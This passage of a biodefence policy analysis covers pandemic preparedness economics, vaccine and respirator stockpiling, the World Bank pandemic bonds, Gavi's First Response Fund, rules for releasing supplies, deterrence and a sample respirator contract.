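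Vaccine modelling also supports preparing early. CEPI's *New study shows all-in-one coronavirus vaccines could save millions of lives* describes a modelled outbreak in which each infected person infects an average of 3.5 others in a population without immunity. In that outbreak, a stockpiled vaccine against the whole group of SARS-like viruses would cut deaths by 43%, even if a vaccine for the specific virus arrived in about three months. The underlying study, *Quantifying the impact of a broadly protective sarbecovirus vaccine*, found that the benefit depends heavily on how well the vaccine works and how fast health systems can give it. Nobody has yet licensed such a vaccine, and it would not help against a virus from another family.

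Minimising cost can also produce a poor plan for an attack. *Pandemic risk management* (2020) models an initial stock of PPE combined with emergency suppliers that deliver a fixed amount each day. Once the model includes the cost of holding stock, the cheapest plan does little to meet demand at the start of the pandemic and concentrates on the first peak. That could leave essential workers unprotected in the weeks before anyone understands the pathogen. A purchaser can prevent this by setting a minimum level of protection from the first day, then choosing the cheapest plan that meets it.

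*Game theory to enhance stock management of Personal Protective Equipment* (2020) simulated a two-wave pandemic and found that starting to stockpile early hardly helped when storage space was scarce, and that ample space did little to make up for a late start.

### How the assumptions could fail

Rare, extreme pandemics have a large effect on the results. The 2023 paper caps pandemic severity at the highest credible estimate for the 1918 influenza, 17.8 deaths per thousand people a year. Without that cap, expected losses rise from $712 billion to about $1.5 trillion a year, so more than half of the total would come from pandemics worse than any in the data. An engineered pandemic could be one of them, but nobody can estimate its probability by extrapolating from past pandemics.

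A worst-case estimate that raises D should also lower s. In the preprint, a 100-day vaccine with extra capacity prevents up to 20% of the losses in mild pandemics but only about 5% in the most severe ones. If an attack that would do $50 trillion of damage has a 0.5% chance of happening each year, the benefit of preparing is therefore about $12.5 billion a year, compared with $50 billion at a 20% share. Even 5% may be too high, because neither model reduces factory output when workers fall ill or stay at home.

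The models allow for vaccines that fail. The 2023 paper assumes a 20% chance that no vaccine works. If an attacker chose a pathogen that raised this to 80%, the harm prevented by building early would fall from $539 billion to roughly $135 billion, still well above the extra cost of $35 billion. When the economists tested more extreme values one at a time, the programme stopped outperforming the alternative only if they cut the probability of a pandemic to a twentieth of their estimate, or assumed that vaccines could prevent 3% of the harm instead of 50%. However, several assumptions could be wrong together, and a deliberate attack makes that more likely.

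The 2023 model assumes that health systems could give vaccines as fast as factories made them. Giving two doses to 70% of the world in six months would take about 60 million injections a day. The World Bank chapter defends this assumption by arguing that supply was the main obstacle in most countries during COVID-19, and that many poorer countries set up mobile clinics quickly once they had doses. But a programme that ended the vaccine shortage could make delivery the main obstacle. In the preprint's version of current policy, rich countries at one point hold 560 million doses they cannot yet use while other countries have none.

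*Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*, a modelling study by Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues, estimates that having a vaccine within 100 days would have prevented about 8.3 million deaths in that pandemic, and that stronger manufacturing and health systems would have raised the total to about 11 million. Some of the money for capacity would therefore be better spent on the staff and clinics that give the vaccine.

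The hardest assumption to defend is that the threat stays the same after the government prepares for it. Suppose a vaccine programme would prevent 30% of the damage from one kind of attack and none from another. If both kinds are equally likely, the programme prevents an average of 15% of the damage, which is worth $7.5 billion a year using the earlier estimates of probability and damage. If attackers learn about the programme and choose the second kind nine times out of ten, the average falls to 3%, worth $1.5 billion a year.

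Few attackers may be able to make that switch if, as Anthropic and OpenAI judge, designing a new weapon still takes rare skill. Some people might also give up if they expected an attack to fail, which would make attacks less likely. But a purchaser can't count on either. It is safer to calculate the benefit separately for each kind of attack and spend the next dollar where the remaining damage is greatest. This favours respirators and clean air over a second vaccine factory of the same type.

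## Current proposals and the triggers that would release supplies

A contract that takes effect too late can fail even if the supplier meets its obligations. The UK's influenza contracts did not take effect in 2009 until the WHO declared a pandemic, so officials who wanted vaccine sooner had to negotiate separately. Since then, international funders have tried releasing money both by fixed rules and by official decision.

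### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

After the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, donors wanted money that would reach poor countries without a new round of fundraising. In 2017 the World Bank sold bonds to investors and signed similar contracts with insurers. Together, the bonds and contracts could pay out up to $425 million. Investors would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met certain conditions. In return they earned premiums, which reached 11.5% on the riskier bonds, according to Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped* (2020).

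The World Bank's *Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility* (2020) lists the conditions for a coronavirus, all of which had to hold:

- at least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began
- there were at least 250 cases, and at least 250 deaths in countries eligible to borrow from the World Bank
- more than 20% of cases were confirmed
- more than one country had at least 20 deaths
- cases in the eligible countries were growing exponentially.

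COVID-19 first met the growth condition on 31 March 2020, but the firm that checked it needed two weeks of data and reported in mid-April. On 27 April, 88 days after the WHO declared an international emergency, the facility's steering body divided $195.84 million, the most the bonds and insurance could pay for a coronavirus, among 64 countries. Countries waited until mid-May for the money, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank abandons pandemic bond instrument after disastrous Covid-19 response* (2020).

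The Bretton Woods Project also objects that investors had collected almost $100 million in interest by the end of February, before any country received help. But insurance normally works this way, and the final payout was almost twice the $107.2 million that donors paid in premiums. The delay is a better criticism, because a 12-week wait would use up nearly two-thirds of the 130 days in which the US aims to make a pandemic vaccine widely available.

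The bonds would have been even less useful against an engineered pathogen, because they paid out only for influenza, coronaviruses, the Ebola and Marburg family and three other diseases.

The same facility had a separate cash fund that its steering body could release at its discretion. The fund paid $61.4 million towards the response to two Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 and 2019, while the bonds paid nothing for either. The fund's money moved within days of approval.

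The World Bank did not renew the bonds when they matured in July 2020, and it closed the facility in April 2021. The Center for Global Development's *A Good Idea Executed Badly* had argued against renewal, while Clarke (2020), in *Now is not the time for the World Bank to step back*, wanted to improve the facility instead of discarding it. Clarke's view has merit, because the bonds failed mainly due to their conditions for paying out. Investors needed rules that nobody could dispute, and an outbreak has to do a lot of harm before it meets such rules.

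### Gavi's fund and its slow second contract

Gavi created its First Response Fund in June 2024 with up to $500 million, which it can spend on vaccines before regulators approve them. It first used the fund that year to buy mpox vaccine, within 40 days of the WHO declaring an emergency, according to Gavi (2026). The 500,000 doses cost $50 million including delivery, as reported in MyJoyOnline's *Global vaccine alliance Gavi to buy 500,000 doses of mpox vaccine*.

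The second use went more slowly. In 2026 an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a species of Ebola virus with no approved vaccine, spread in the Democratic Republic of Congo. On 29 May Gavi released $50 million, the most its chief executive can approve without the board, and set aside $40 million of it for vaccines (Gavi, 2026). It had not yet decided what kind of contract to offer. Almost four weeks later, Gavi and UNICEF were asking manufacturers about their plans (Gavi, 2026).

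Gavi announced a purchase agreement with the Serum Institute of India on 24 November, 179 days after releasing the money. It covers up to 1.5 million doses, which Gavi will buy only if trials succeed, regulators approve the vaccine and health authorities recommend it. The University of Oxford's *Oxford Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine candidate receives CEPI backing* (2026) reported just over 900 suspected cases at the start of June. allAfrica's *Gavi Signs Agreement With Serum Institute of India to Secure Rapid Access* (2026) reported more than 11,600 cases and 5,700 deaths by the time of the agreement.

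The slow contract may not have delayed the vaccine much. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Gavi Deals Secures Access To Ebola Bundibugyo Candidate Vaccine* that the Serum Institute had already made the active ingredient for more than half a million doses, and that trial results were not due until early 2027. But six months of negotiation would be far too long in a pandemic that spread as fast as Omicron. Gavi had money and an official who could release it quickly, but no contract ready to sign.

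The fund is also small. Gavi cites an estimate that a pandemic would require $50 billion to $100 billion in emergency financing, at least 100 times what the fund holds. Gavi also says no similar fund exists for goods other than vaccines.

### Borrowing before approval

Development banks could lend on that scale, but their rules have delayed access to the money. In October 2020 the World Bank offered $12 billion for COVID-19 vaccines, but only for those that several regulators had approved. No vaccine qualified until January 2021, according to an article in the Oman Observer. Rich countries had been ordering vaccines for months by then.

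The World Bank has been preparing a Day Zero Financing Framework that would let countries borrow to buy products before they are approved. Newsroom America reported that the UK backed it in September 2026. The Center for Global Development's *Getting the World Bank's New At-Risk Financing Plans Across the Finish Line* suggests giving priority to countries that order early and guaranteeing that they can still receive free doses later. Otherwise, a poor country might do better by waiting for donations.

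If a product fails, a country that borrowed to buy it would still owe the money, which could discourage early orders. The World Bank could also buy some doses itself before countries order them, with a limit on its losses. The Center for Global Development calculates that $1.5 billion would buy about 38 million courses of vaccine, after allowing for a high risk of failure. That would be enough for the 34 million key health workers in countries eligible for World Bank loans.

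### Rules and judgement when an attack is hidden

An attacker might release a pathogen secretly, and governments could argue for months about whether the outbreak was natural. Sherwood-Randall's *Deterrence by Resilience* (Harvard Belfer Center, August 2026) recommends that the US develop better tools to detect signs that a pathogen was engineered and to trace an attack to its source. These tools would help investigators, but the release of supplies should not depend on their findings, because nurses need the same respirators whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate.

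The remaining question is how much evidence to require. Releasing supplies too soon wastes money, and releasing them too late costs lives. If *p* is the chance that the threat is real, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *L* the loss from waiting for better evidence, a government should act when:

*p > F ÷ (F + L)*

A single trigger for all supplies would release respirators too late or vaccines too early, because a false alarm would waste far more money on vaccines. Suppose waiting two weeks would do $2 billion of damage in a real pandemic. If sending out reusable respirators and starting filter production would waste $20 million in a false alarm, the government should act once the chance of a real threat passes 1%. If making vaccine would waste $1.7 billion on doses that can't be used, the government should wait until the chance is about 46%.

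Fixed rules protect against delays by officials who fear blame for a false alarm. But rules depend on data, and a country may delay reporting an outbreak because it expects others to restrict travel and trade. Rules can also omit a threat that nobody expected, as the bonds' list of diseases did, whereas officials could still respond to it.

For goods that are cheap to release, a combination of rules and official judgment seems best. Either a rule or a named official could start deliveries, which would continue unless the official stopped them within 48 hours and published the reason, so any delay would take a deliberate decision. For expensive purchases, the rule could release enough money to start production and leave the full order to officials.

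### What exercises can show

Governments can practise these decisions. The Crimson Contagion exercise gave the US an accurate warning in 2019, but the government had not acted on it by the time COVID-19 arrived. An exercise can reveal that two agencies each expect the other to sign an order, but it cannot prove that an official would sign one worth $2 billion on weak evidence, because the participants spend no money and take no blame. The organisers also choose the pathogen and the pace of the outbreak, so the results partly reflect their assumptions.

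Tabletop exercises do not test whether factories can produce the supplies. *Closing the Deal* (2025), a report on pandemic financing by the G20 High Level Independent Panel, proposes one or two "live fire" exercises a year in each region. Manufacturers would make and sell real products, while funders practised payments, quality checks and deliveries across borders. This would provide much better evidence about production, but it could not show whether a government would block exports in a real emergency.

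### The main proposals

Sherwood-Randall proposes a National Strategic Bio Readiness Reserve for the US, modelled on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, in which airlines promise the military aircraft for emergencies and in return can compete for its peacetime business. Members of the new reserve would provide laboratories, computing power, product development and manufacturing capacity. Regular government work could sustain such a reserve through years without an emergency.

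The comparison with airlines is too optimistic in one respect. Daily flights show that an airline's aircraft can fly, but a company that has made one medicine well for years may still fail at an unfamiliar vaccine. The reserve would therefore need production tests to avoid repeating the failure at Emergent's Baltimore plant. The reserve also does not solve the problem of the first weeks, so the report separately recommends investing in capacity to supply PPE quickly.

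The G20 panel proposes a new facility that would invest $5 million to $15 million in each suitable manufacturer in poorer regions before an emergency, then release more money under triggers agreed in advance. Each company would aim to increase its output to between 1.5 and 3 times normal. That might be enough for some medicines, but not for masks. Even tripling the 3.5 million masks a week that France made in March 2020 would have left the country far short. The panel's plan for regional stockpiles of reusable respirators is therefore at least as important as its plan for factories.

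The panel also wants a template purchase contract, which could have saved Gavi months in 2026. Under it, a manufacturer would promise poorer countries the best prices and delivery times it gives any customer paying a similar amount upfront. This clause would help with prices, but when doses are scarce, a manufacturer cannot deliver to every buyer first.

Europe's current plans are more modest. The EU's strategy for medical countermeasures now treats deliberate attacks as a priority, according to Emergent BioSolutions (2026), which sells biodefence products. The EU's €34 million pilot for gloves and FFP2 masks would provide some stock quickly, but it gives the EU a priority right to buy without obliging it to buy anything. The UK has pledged up to £100 million to CEPI, which funds vaccine development, so the money will not increase the stock available on the first day of an outbreak.

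Pfizer shelved a promising antiviral after the SARS outbreak of 2002 because the market had disappeared. It resumed work when COVID-19 arrived, and patients waited almost two years for the resulting pill. *Advance Market Commitment for Broad-Spectrum Antivirals*, a 2024 proposal from the University of Chicago's Market Shaping Accelerator, would offer a $3.5 billion reward for a drug that works against many viruses and reduces transmission. The winner would maintain a stockpile of 20 million doses for 20 years and supply another 60 million in an outbreak. A country that paid 10% of the cost would receive 10% of the doses.

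The proposal estimates the benefits at $3.7 trillion, about 1,000 times the cost. That is hard to believe for 80 million doses, because it comes to about $46,000 a dose and a fifth of all future pandemic losses in the 2023 cost-benefit paper. It could be true only if the drug stopped pandemics early. But even if the estimate were 100 times too high, the benefits would still be about ten times the cost. The larger uncertainty is whether anyone can invent such a drug, though an advance market commitment leaves most of that risk with the firms. Governments would still have to commit the money.

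| Proposal | Speed | Use against an unknown pathogen | Survival through quiet years | Reliability of both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US readiness reserve | Months for a new vaccine | Good, if members can switch products | Good, if they get regular work | Depends on production tests |
| G20 panel's manufacturers and respirator stocks | Days for stock, longer for factories | Good for respirators | Fair, with help from ordinary sales | Better with the template contract |
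| EU glove and mask pilot | Days for stock | Good for airborne pathogens | Weak, because it lasts three years | Weak, because the EU need not buy |
| Antiviral AMC | Days once the drug exists, which may take years | Depends on the drug | Good, if donors protect the money | Good, with an independent judge |

### Who should pay

The G20 panel recommends that richer and upper-middle-income countries spend 0.5% to 1% of their defence and security budgets on biosecurity, which would total at least $12 billion to $25 billion a year. The low end would more than cover the $7.4 billion yearly cost of the worldwide vaccine programme described earlier. Defence budgets are a realistic source of money because they are growing while foreign aid is shrinking. Defence ministries may buy supplies for soldiers first, so the contracts should reserve a share for civilian workers.

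rebuilding.tech's *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats* criticises rules that limit some existing US biodefence funding to certain countermeasures, mainly drugs and vaccines. Letting officials also spend this money on respirators and air filters would cost nothing extra.

There is also a case for charging AI companies, since their products may be raising the risk. The amount would be hard to set because forecasts of the added risk vary widely. A government could charge companies whose models reach a high rating for biological capability, but companies largely rate their own models, so the charge would give them a reason to choose a lower rating. A flat fee on all the largest developers would avoid creating that incentive.

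Voluntary gifts from AI companies or philanthropies could start sooner. The Gates Foundation helped fund the pneumococcal advance market commitment, and the G20 panel wants philanthropies to pay for testing manufacturers. But a donor can lose interest or run short of money, so a gift meant to support a long contract should go into escrow at the start.

### Whether readiness deters attackers

Sherwood-Randall argues that visible preparation could prevent some attacks by making attackers less confident of success. She calls this deterrence by resilience and presents it as a response to the limits of the two usual methods, threatening punishment and convincing an enemy that an attack will fail. In practice it overlaps considerably with both, since better tracing makes punishment more likely and better protection makes attacks more likely to fail.

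The US official Robert Kadlec wants to combine faster countermeasures with a warning that users of biological weapons "will regret their choice", according to DVIDS's *Dr. Robert Kadlec Unveils National Biodeterrence Efforts at DTRA-NDU Report Rollout*. Participants in a 2019 workshop organised by Sandia National Laboratories discussed making such weapons obsolete. According to their report, smallpox is a less attractive weapon because the US already holds enough smallpox vaccine for every American.

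This argument works best for a state that wants a military advantage. It is much weaker for an attacker who wants to kill as many people as possible and does not expect to survive, or who does not consider the defences. An attacker who does study the defences might choose another pathogen. Nobody can tell whether the smallpox stockpile has deterred anyone, because there is no record of why an attack did not happen.

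Even under generous assumptions, deterrence has a modest effect. Suppose AI adds 0.4 percentage points a year to the risk, half of it from attackers who care whether they will succeed, and visible readiness deters a third of those attackers. The added risk would fall to about 0.33 points a year. This would be a useful extra benefit, but a government should buy supplies only if they are worth having when deterrence fails.

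Governments also have to decide what to reveal about their stockpiles. Announcing that every essential worker has a respirator does little to help an attacker, but publishing a full list of stockpiled drugs and vaccines shows an attacker which pathogens to avoid. Officials could publish audits of respirator stocks and keep some details of the drug stockpile secret.

### A sample contract for reusable respirators

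Suppose a government wants to give 20 million essential workers reusable respirators that cost $50 each. It could buy half in the first two years and the rest over the next eight. That would protect many people soon and still give the manufacturer steady orders.

The government would put the first $500 million in escrow. Respirators suit escrow because they are unlikely to become useless as threats change. If a later government cancelled the remaining orders, it would have to reimburse the manufacturer for any investment it had not yet recovered, unless the government cancelled because the manufacturer had failed to perform.

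The manufacturer would also receive a yearly fee for spare capacity to make filters, based on what it had shown it could produce. A manufacturer that promised 100,000 filters a day but made only 60,000 in its last test would be paid for 60,000. A $10 filter that lasts five years costs $2 a year to replace. For a 360-day emergency with a 90-day ramp time, the highest fee worth paying under the earlier formula is $540 a year per filter of daily output, before storage costs. Competitive bidding should bring the actual fee well below that.

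Once a year, the government would place a large order without warning and buy the filters the plant made. An independent laboratory would test samples. A short exercise cannot show that a plant could complete a 90-day expansion, so every few years the exercise should last the full 90 days. The new filters would replace older ones in the reserve.

With one filter per worker and a five-year shelf life, at least 4 million filters would have to leave the reserve each year. The supplier would sell them to factories, construction companies and hospitals at least six months before they expired. It could not promise the same stock to anyone else. Employers would keep workers' fit tests up to date.

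Any one of three events would start deliveries: an emergency declaration by the WHO or the national government, confirmation by two independent laboratories that an unexplained airborne disease is spreading between people in more than one place, or an order from a named official. Deliveries could start without proof of an attack. The official could stop deliveries within 48 hours, but would have to publish the reason and pay the supplier's costs. The government would publish these rules so that employers know what to expect.

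A supplier that failed to deliver would pay the market price of the missing goods on that day. The government would pay interest on late payments. If the government changed the technical standard or seized goods made for other customers, it would compensate the supplier.

| Term | Record so far |
|---|---|
| Protected money | Binding pledges worked for the pneumococcal vaccine. Escrow for an emergency reserve is untested. |
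| Payment on cancellation | British break clauses usually cover suppliers' reasonable costs. Covering unrecovered investment in reserve capacity is untested. |
| Fee for proven capacity | The EU pays factories to stay ready, but no pandemic has tested them. Tying the fee to test results is untested. |
| Surprise production tests | Untested |
| Rotation | Works when customers use enough of the stock. Ontario bought far more than it could rotate. |
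| Public trigger | Fixed rules were slow in 2009 and 2020. Combining them with an official's power to start or stop deliveries is untested. |
| Supplier pays the market price of missing goods | Untested |
| Penalties on the buyer | Pfizer has sued governments that refused vaccine deliveries. Compensation for seized goods or changed standards is untested here. |

A government could try the untested terms on a small scale. The 200,000 respirators that Johns Hopkins recommends would cost about $10 million, and a contract of that size could include every term in the table. Before ordering millions more, the government could use two years of surprise tests to find out whether the supplier can deliver.
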